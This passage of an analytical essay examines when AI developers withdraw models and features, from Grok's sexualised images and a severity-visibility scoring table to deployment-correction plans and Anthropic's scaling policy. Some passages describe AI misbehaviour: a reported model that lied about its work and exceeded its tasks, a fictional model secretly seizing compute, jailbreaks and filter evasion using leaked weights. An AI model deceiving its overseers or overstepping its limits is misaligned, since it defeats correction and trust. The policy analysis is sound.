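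In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on January 14. Five days later, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that the tool was still running there with limited government intervention. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to spread intimate deepfakes without consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint, a requirement that was due to take effect in May 2026. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify, and noted that victims have to find and report each image themselves.

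#### Where the retreat stopped

X's restrictions on Grok followed public visibility rather than severity of harm. The company restricted Grok on X, where a woman could find an altered photo under her own post and researchers could count such photos by the thousand. It did not restrict Grok's app and website, which produced images in private. AI Forensics, citing Wired, describes content made there that showed full nudity and sexual acts and was far more explicit than anything Grok posted on X.

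Some abusers apparently expected publicity to bring restrictions. Indicator cites a 404 Media report on Telegram groups that traded sexual deepfakes. One member complained that all the public requests on X would "destroy grok fakes" and wanted people to make them in private groups.

But legal risk predicts nearly the same boundary. In February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, so it covered Grok's posts on X but not its private conversations. AI Forensics said the EU's Digital Services Act had a similar gap and warned that harmful features would survive on Grok's own site as pressure on X grew. The first restriction also came on or just before the day of Ofcom's deadline, more than a week after the surge began.

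It may soon be easier to tell whether the law or publicity matters more. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first days of December 2026, and it applies to the tools themselves. If Grok's app stops making these pictures in Europe but not elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the law matters more, because the app's pictures will be just as private as before.

### Scoring severity and visibility

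People who argue about whether withdrawals follow visibility or severity often choose examples that suit them. Fixed scoring rules make those choices easier to challenge. The rules below give each case up to six points for severity and up to six for visibility.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** people harmed | Up to hundreds | Thousands | Tens of thousands or more |
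| **Severity:** seriousness | Offence or confusion | Loss of money, privacy or reputation | Sexual abuse, serious illness or death |
| **Severity:** permanence | A correction undoes it | Partly reversible | Irreversible |
| **Visibility:** who can see the fault | Insiders or the person affected | Outsiders, with some effort | Anyone, at once |
| **Visibility:** coverage | None | Forums or specialist press | National news |
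| **Visibility:** organised reaction | None | Companies, unions or campaigners | Regulators or legislators |

A harm counts as grave if it scores four or more points. A single death always qualifies, because it scores two points for seriousness and two for permanence. A fault counts as conspicuous if it scores three or more points. The visibility score must reflect the day before the company's first step, because news of the withdrawal would otherwise make every withdrawn product look conspicuous.

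Apple's summaries, for example, score three points for severity and four for visibility. For severity, they probably misled tens of thousands of people (2 points) and damaged the reputation of news organisations (1), but a correction could undo most of the harm (0). For visibility, outsiders could see the errors only through screenshots (1), but national news covered them (2), and the BBC and a press freedom group complained (1).

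The table places nine cases, with severity first and visibility second in the brackets.

| | Conspicuous | Little seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave** | Grok on X (6, 6): restricted after about 12 days, still available elsewhere<br>Character.AI's chats for teenagers (4, 5): closed after about a year | GPT-4o's milder flattery (4, 2): left in place for over three months<br>Fable 5's jailbreak (6 if officials' fears were right, 0): model closed within hours of the first government call |
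| **Mild** | Gemini's images of people (2, 4): suspended after a day<br>Galactica (1, 3): closed after two days<br>Muse Image's use of Instagram accounts (2, 5): removed after about two days<br>Apple's news summaries (3, 4): suspended after eight weeks | ChatGPT's browsing (2, 2): switched off after about a week |

Neither visibility nor severity of harm explains how quickly companies withdrew models and features. Both the conspicuous cases and the others include quick and slow withdrawals. Companies acted within about a week in four of the five mild cases but in only one of the four grave ones, and in that case the government ordered the withdrawal.

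A likely reason companies acted slowly on grave harms is that these mostly came from things customers wanted, such as GPT-4o's warmth and Grok's editing, while most of the mild faults were in extras that a company could easily drop.

Several placements are open to dispute:

- **Muse Image** gets no points for people harmed, because the feature ran for only three days and there is no evidence of wide misuse. Meta exposed every adult's public account unless the owner opted out, however. If exposure counts as harm, the feature scores four for severity and becomes a grave, conspicuous case that a company fixed within days, which would help the visibility argument.
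- **Fable 5** is grave only if the jailbreak could have unlocked much more than Amazon's researchers obtained. By Anthropic's account it would score close to zero.
- **Character.AI** belongs in the "little seen" column for the time before the first lawsuit. The company kept the chats open in both periods.
- **GPT-4o's milder flattery** is grave only if it contributed to the crises and deaths that users' families describe, which the courts have yet to decide.
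- **Galactica** only just counts as conspicuous. Most of the early criticism came from researchers and people joking online, so a slightly stricter threshold would move it.

The severity ranking of Grok and Gemini depends least on the rating rules, since no reasonable change to them would make Gemini's images of soldiers worse than Grok's sexual images of children. Both faults were publicly visible, but Google completely withdrew the feature with the milder fault, while X only partly restricted the one with the more serious fault.

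### What incident databases can and can't add

A larger set of cases might give a clearer answer. The AI Incident Database looks suitable, since the version Richards and colleagues studied contains 4,743 press reports. The number of reports about an incident could serve as a rough measure of its visibility, which would allow a check of whether companies were more likely to respond to incidents with more reports.

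That test would probably mislead. Richards and colleagues found that a single enthusiastic volunteer often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of reports also mixes severity with visibility, which the test would need to separate. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), Sean McGregor's founding paper for the database, notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational.

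The study is more useful on how companies respond. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. These included Microsoft's on Tay, Google's on Gemini, and one from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. All five incidents were hard to deny, which suggests that ease of proof matters, but five statements are too few to establish this.

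Richards and colleagues found a tagged response in only seven incidents where one organisation had both built and run a system that harmed its users. In three, authorities used existing law to hold the organisation to account. Most of the others drew a minor response, such as a statement or the temporary disabling of a feature. Organisations that suffered harm seemed to get better responses than individuals did. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused Twitter users, but opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation.

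Serious harm and wide attention can prompt lawmakers to act without leading any developer to withdraw a tool. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-made nude pictures of female classmates. The database links 21 responses to this incident, more than to almost any other, from parents, the school, police and politicians. New Jersey promised new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. No developer withdrew anything, because nobody had publicly identified the tool, whereas in the Grok case everyone knew from the start which company was responsible.

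These numbers come almost entirely from English-language press reports. They fit the idea that companies respond to both law and undeniable evidence, but they can't show how much each matters.

### Rival explanations for the same cases

Visible faults are often easier to prove, which helps explain why OpenAI left some of GPT-4o's less obvious flattery in place. Ease of proof does not explain X's response to Grok well, because X did not shut the tool down even though the evidence was public and users had got the pictures with simple requests.

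The cost of a full withdrawal better explains the Grok case. On January 6, X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the site its highest engagement ever, although he didn't mention the images. Limiting the tool to subscribers let X reduce the abuse while keeping, and possibly increasing, its income from the feature. Technical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle, since X changed the rules for its whole platform twice within a week.

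X's own behaviour also gives some independent support for legal risk as an explanation. During its investigation, Ofcom discovered that accounts without an age check could see pornography on X in particular circumstances. This obscure flaw had little to do with the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately, and apparently completely, when Ofcom raised it privately, but made only a partial correction to Grok after worldwide outrage. The age-check flaw was presumably much cheaper to fix, so cost may also explain part of the difference.

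The owner's attitude is another factor. According to Indicator, CNN reported that the surge followed a meeting in which Musk expressed frustration at the limits on Grok's image and video tools. On January 7 and 8, when the abuse was at its height, he published or shared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's growth and features. He did warn that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. By contrast, in 2024 he called the biased answers of Google's Gemini "extremely alarming".

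As a sign of xAI's priorities before the scandal, Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. With so few people, xAI might have struggled to respond well even if Musk had wanted it to.

Musk's attitude as owner seems to me a necessary part of the explanation for Grok, because public embarrassment leads to a withdrawal only if the people in charge feel embarrassed. Google's managers apologised for Gemini within two days of the first complaints, and OpenAI treated the behaviour people mocked in GPT-4o as a fault to correct. But Musk also stood to gain from Grok's growth, so his attitude and his commercial interest would have had the same effect, and we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

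### Harms and withdrawals that nobody sees

The second premise, that grave but hidden harms persist for months, has a deeper problem because outsiders usually learn of a hidden harm only after it has lasted long enough to produce a lawsuit or an investigation. If a company finds such a harm early and quietly removes it, outsiders never count the case.

Public records can mislead researchers because they omit faults that companies fix privately. For example, a company's own tests might find 50 serious faults that no outsider has noticed. The company fixes 45 of them within a week without telling anyone, but the other five keep hurting people until lawsuits expose them a year later. A researcher relying on public records would find only those five, each of which lasted a year, and conclude that the company ignores harm the public can't see, even though it fixed 90% of the faults within a week.

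The error can also go the other way. If the same company has another 200 grave faults that nobody discovers, it has fixed only 45 out of 250, or 18%. The researcher would see the same five cases either way. Public evidence can show that some grave hidden harms persist, but not how often companies correct them.

Withdrawals over mild faults can also go unrecorded, because a company may quietly remove a slightly broken feature in its next update without journalists or users noting it as a withdrawal. This could explain why the "mild and little seen" part of the table is almost empty.

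Defenders of the companies also reply to the sceptics that public attention is how a developer learns how severe a harm is. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't read every conversation, so it relies on complaints, journalists and researchers to find harm. On this view, a company that responds to public attention is using the best evidence it has.

The Grok case partly supports this reply. Researchers could estimate the number of sexualised images only because Grok posted them in public. Before those estimates, there were only scattered complaints; the estimates showed abuse on an enormous scale. Indicator reports that Wired also found people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make sexualised images without consent. No comparable count exists for those chatbots, so nobody outside the companies can say how severe that problem was.

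Once a company knows that a harm is severe, further publicity can add pressure but not much information. OpenAI's leaders received strange emails from distressed or deluded users before the public heard of such cases. After the first weeks of January, X and xAI also had plenty of evidence that Grok could undress real people in images, and the app still allowed it.

Companies also influence how much the public sees. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch into such images, which he says are a problem well beyond Grok. In 2023 Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it collected data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. If a company can make research harder, a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that its product is safe.

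Aviation depends less on which accidents attract attention. Richards and colleagues describe how specialist teams investigate accidents in depth and public databases, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board's, keep the detailed results. The AI Incident Database was inspired by this system but has no investigators of its own, so it may never record a severe harm that no journalist notices.

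## Whether withdrawal after release can replace restraint before it

A developer can withdraw a product only for harms it knows about, and some harms come to light late or never. This limits how far a developer can rely on iterative deployment. Few people would object to developers being able to withdraw a product, but there is disagreement about whether that ability justifies less testing, or a shorter wait, before release.

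Releasing first and withdrawing later is enough only under four conditions:

1. Somebody notices the harm in time.
2. The developer can take the product back.
3. The damage is reversible.
4. The developer will act even if it loses revenue.

If each condition held for 90% of faults, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66%. In practice, the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A rude chatbot answer usually meets all four, while help with building a weapon may fail several, because the user keeps quiet about it and nobody can take the knowledge back.

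### Noticing the harm in time

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues explain why tests before release will miss some risks. A model can become more capable after launch, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. Some harms appear only when the model interacts with other companies' systems, and some take a long time to develop. These are good reasons to keep the power to withdraw a model, but they also suggest that the developer may notice a problem late.

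Some failures happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. OpenAI's removal of the flattering GPT-4o update took five days, which was quick for a chatbot but would be far too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want some restrictions to start automatically.

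One fictional scenario shows how hard it is to choose the trigger for withdrawal. A model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. The developer has a rule that cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

Only about a tenth of the wrong answers reach a person, because other software uses the rest. If the 3% limit counts all answers, users could flag at most 1.5% of them during the first hour. The rule would then take effect only when 30% of answers were wrong. A lower limit would trigger sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who see too many start to ignore them.

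Obviously wrong answers are fairly easy to notice after release. Misuse is harder to detect, because a person who gets useful advice on making a weapon has no reason to complain, and a patient attacker can spread requests over weeks so that none of them triggers an alert.

A model may also conceal what it does. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model hid what it had and hadn't done and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. By holding the model back, OpenAI did not have to rely on customers to notice behaviour the model concealed.

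### Taking the product back

Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2 shows how little time a developer has to reconsider releasing open weights. On April 15, 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia announced this family of language models and published model files. Microsoft deleted the files from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised the next day, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, according to Android Authority.

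Microsoft had a rule that its Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. The researchers whose model was taken down wrote that they hadn't released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new process.

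404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before the deletion. One user put the most advanced version back on Hugging Face, where the page *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) gives instructions for running it. Another Hugging Face page (2024) offers the smallest version and describes its files as "taken down by microsoft". That page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone share the files and which the owner can't revoke, so Microsoft may have had no legal way to stop the copying.

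OctoAI, a company that ran open models for other businesses, had put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as it appeared. It kept offering the model after Microsoft deleted it, and published its own toxicity test results. OctoAI thus did a version of the check that Microsoft had skipped, while the model was already in use.

There is no sign that WizardLM-2 seriously harmed anyone, so the failed withdrawal may have mattered little. But Microsoft hadn't finished its checks when it published the files. If the missing test had covered help with biological weapons, and the model would have failed it, those few hours would have been enough to permanently lose control of a dangerous model.

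Google's withdrawal of Gemma, another family of open models, was partial from the start. On October 31, 2025, Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for software developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had complained that the model made up criminal allegations against her. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool", according to TechCrunch. VentureBeat notes that AI Studio already required users to declare that they were developers, so this requirement had evidently not kept others out.

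After Google removed Gemma from one website, developers could still reach it through Google's API, and copies that people had already downloaded were unaffected. The removal makes sense if the main danger was that casual users would treat Gemma as a reference work, since developers are more likely to know that language models invent things. It did not make the model more accurate. Meta had made a similar choice three years earlier, when it closed Galactica's public demo but left the model files available to researchers.

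An open model can also force the withdrawal of a hosted one. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional scenarios, somebody leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use that model to write prompts that get past the filters on a second company's more capable hosted model. The second company can't repair its filters fast enough. It considers keeping access for trusted customers, but closes the model to everyone because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

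Cloud companies could give back some of the control that developers lose. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on rented computers, so a cloud company could help identify who is running a dangerous open model and shut it down. This would make mass misuse harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a small model at home, such as the smallest WizardLM-2.

Safeguards don't solve the problem either, because people can remove them from open weights. All the important safety decisions about open weights therefore come before release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required the company to show, before releasing a highly capable model, that realistic attackers would be very unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. A footnote adds that passing such tests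 may be "difficult or impossible" for a model whose weights are public.

### Undoing the damage

Even a developer with full control of its model can usually only prevent further harm.

| Harm | What a withdrawal prevents | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| A rude answer | More rude answers | Little, after an apology |
| A false accusation | New accusations from the same service | Readers who believed it, and any copies |
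| A leaked or faked intimate image | New images from the same tool | Copies that others have saved or shared |
| Working instructions for a weapon | Help for the next person who asks | Everything the first person learned |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm from an incident, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If somebody is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, closing that person's account may contain the incident, but not if the design has already circulated. The developer can still stop other people from getting similar help, which is worthwhile but does nothing about the first design.

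The harm from a false accusation can be only partly undone, because a correction may not reach everyone who saw the claim. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says that Gemma linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to invented allegations of child abuse, and made up links to news articles as evidence. In a letter quoted by Android Authority, she called this "an act of defamation". Three weeks after Google's announcement, she wrote again to Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, complaining that the company had not responded meaningfully. A senator can publicise her denial, but a private person might never learn that a model had made such a claim.

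An example with invented numbers shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company and its customers $30 million in delayed benefits. Without the testing, the company might launch a faulty product, but it would withdraw that product after three days. If the fault did $1 million of damage a day, the total damage would be $3 million. Even perfect testing would save far less than it costs, so the company should release first.

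Now suppose the fault has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in permanent damage during those three days. The expected loss is $100 million, even though the withdrawal is no slower than before. Testing is now worth the delay if it has at least a 30% chance of finding the fault.

OpenAI's argument for learning from real use is strongest when the tests have less than a 30% chance of finding the fault. If the chance is only 10%, the tests save an expected $10 million and aren't worth a $30 million delay. But poor tests don't make it safe to release the product to everyone. The company could start with a small group of trusted users, which would reveal some faults while exposing far fewer people, or hold the product back until better tests exist.

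### Acting against the company's own revenue

Companies have mostly been slow to withdraw models and features that customers valued. The most dangerous future models are likely to be expensive to withdraw, because a highly capable model will probably have many paying customers.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the costs of withdrawing a model. The company loses income during the interruption. Some customers will move to competitors and stay there, and others may sue if their contracts don't allow for an interruption. A careful company bears these costs while less careful rivals gain customers. Developers may also worry that open models will soon offer the same dangerous ability, so that a costly withdrawal would delay access to it by only a few months.

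The prospect of an easy withdrawal can also weaken checks before release. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may lead companies to play down risks so they can launch sooner, leading to "undue reliance" on later corrections. They found evidence of companies rushing products out and of companies delaying them for safety tests, so they were unsure how large this effect is.

Some of the costs are easier to handle if the company settles them in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest several measures:

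- contracts that explicitly allow the developer to restrict or withdraw a model;
- exceptions to any promise that the service will be available for a minimum share of the time, so that a developer doesn't feel forced to restore a dangerous model;
- agreed refunds or credits, which may differ between individual subscribers and businesses;
- a shared fund, modelled on the mutual insurance clubs of shipping companies, that would cover part of a member's losses if it had to withdraw a model.

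The shared fund is the most interesting of these because it addresses competition directly. If rivals help pay for a withdrawal, the company that acts responsibly is at less of a disadvantage. But the fund could also make careless releases cheaper, since a company would pay only part of the cost of its own mistakes. It would need strict rules on who can join and when it pays. O'Brien and colleagues also see this need, mainly to stop members from benefiting without contributing fairly.

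Another solution is to share the decision with people who don't depend on the revenue. O'Brien and colleagues compare AI with trials of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, several of which stopped after a participant fell ill. The researcher running such a trial must report the illness to the company, which must tell the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial, and regulators review the board's advice on whether to restart it. The process can be cumbersome (AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial), but it prevents a company from dismissing an illness on its own.

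### Planning a withdrawal in advance

O'Brien and colleagues adapt their plan from the way organisations respond to cyberattacks. It has four stages:

1. **Preparation:** The developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and sets a trigger for each danger. It decides who may order which response, trains those people and agrees on fallback systems with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis:** Staff keep testing the model for dangerous abilities after release, watch requests and answers for warning signs, and collect reports from outsiders. They sort real incidents from false alarms and deal with the most serious first.
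3. **Execution:** The developer alerts the government and any other companies affected, contains the harm and looks for its cause. Customers whose work is critical to safety switch to their fallback systems.
4. **Recovery and follow-up:** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outside experts, before anyone authorises the model's return. It also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

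One recommendation is to make one team clearly responsible for the whole process, perhaps a security operations centre, which monitors a company's computer systems around the clock.

Their example of a trigger concerns biological weapons. The developer acts if it finds evidence that somebody has used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same abilities to design. The second trigger is more useful because it lets the developer respond before anybody makes something dangerous. The developer holds an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the model and everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer has solved the problem.

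The plan mainly helps with two of the four conditions. Monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice a harm, and a trigger set in advance makes it harder for managers to justify waiting. The plan can't undo irreversible damage. It also leaves out open-weight models, where O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions largely unenforceable.

They also don't present the plan as a substitute for caution before release. They write that "prevention is the best cure" and want an extremely high bar for bringing back any model found to be capable of causing a catastrophe. They leave open what a company should do if it finds a serious risk in a released model and doesn't expect to fix it for a long time.

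*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later made the plan part of a broader approach called defence in depth, which combines several layers of protection in case one fails. In this approach, the power to withdraw a model comes after risk assessment and covers what the assessment missed. A developer that skipped the earlier layers would need withdrawal to work every time. The paper also stresses that corrections depend on continuous logging and on thresholds set beforehand.

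### What Anthropic has promised

A plan to withdraw models after release matters most if developers commit to it. Anthropic once made a fairly firm promise to withdraw a model, but later dropped the promise.

Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending certain requests to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one whose abilities fell below the danger threshold. The original could return once the stronger safeguards were ready. The company also promised to rehearse for emergencies, including a severe jailbreak that forced it to restrict access.

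Anthropic expected to need a full withdrawal only rarely. It also reserved the option to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the overall danger.

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version took effect on July 8, 2026, and contains no promise to withdraw a model already in use. It says instead that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

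Anthropic makes firmer promises in the policy about models that could automate its own research or dramatically speed up AI progress. It says it will delay development and deployment as needed to meet a high safety standard if it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case that theirs are safe. The word "delay" fits a model awaiting release much better than one that customers already use.

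Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, explaining whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If the argument for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

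Anthropic justifies the change by saying that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. This argument is reasonable for dangers that many models share, but weaker for a fault in one company's model, such as a tendency to deceive users, because withdrawing that model removes the danger whatever competitors do.

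Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so relying on it means trusting the company. Anthropic could change the earlier policy too, and did. But the old wording gave outsiders something definite to check. If Anthropic had left a model online without adequate safeguards, critics could have pointed to a broken promise. Under the new wording, they would have to show that the company hadn't considered a pause strongly enough.

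The new policy does add public safety goals, and Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That gives the company a reputational reason to meet them, but they cover general improvements to its precautions and don't commit it to withdrawing anything.

No known withdrawal was triggered by a threshold in a developer's own safety framework. Companies have cited inaccuracy, misuse, privacy complaints or unexpected behaviour, and Anthropic closed Fable 5 because the government ordered it to. Anthropic's thresholds might not have covered that case, because they concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. The May 2025 version of its framework listed cyberattacks only as a capability to keep studying and set no fixed threshold for them.

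Such thresholds mainly determine which safeguards a model needs before launch. When a threshold works as intended, the company strengthens its safeguards or postpones the release, so it has nothing to withdraw.
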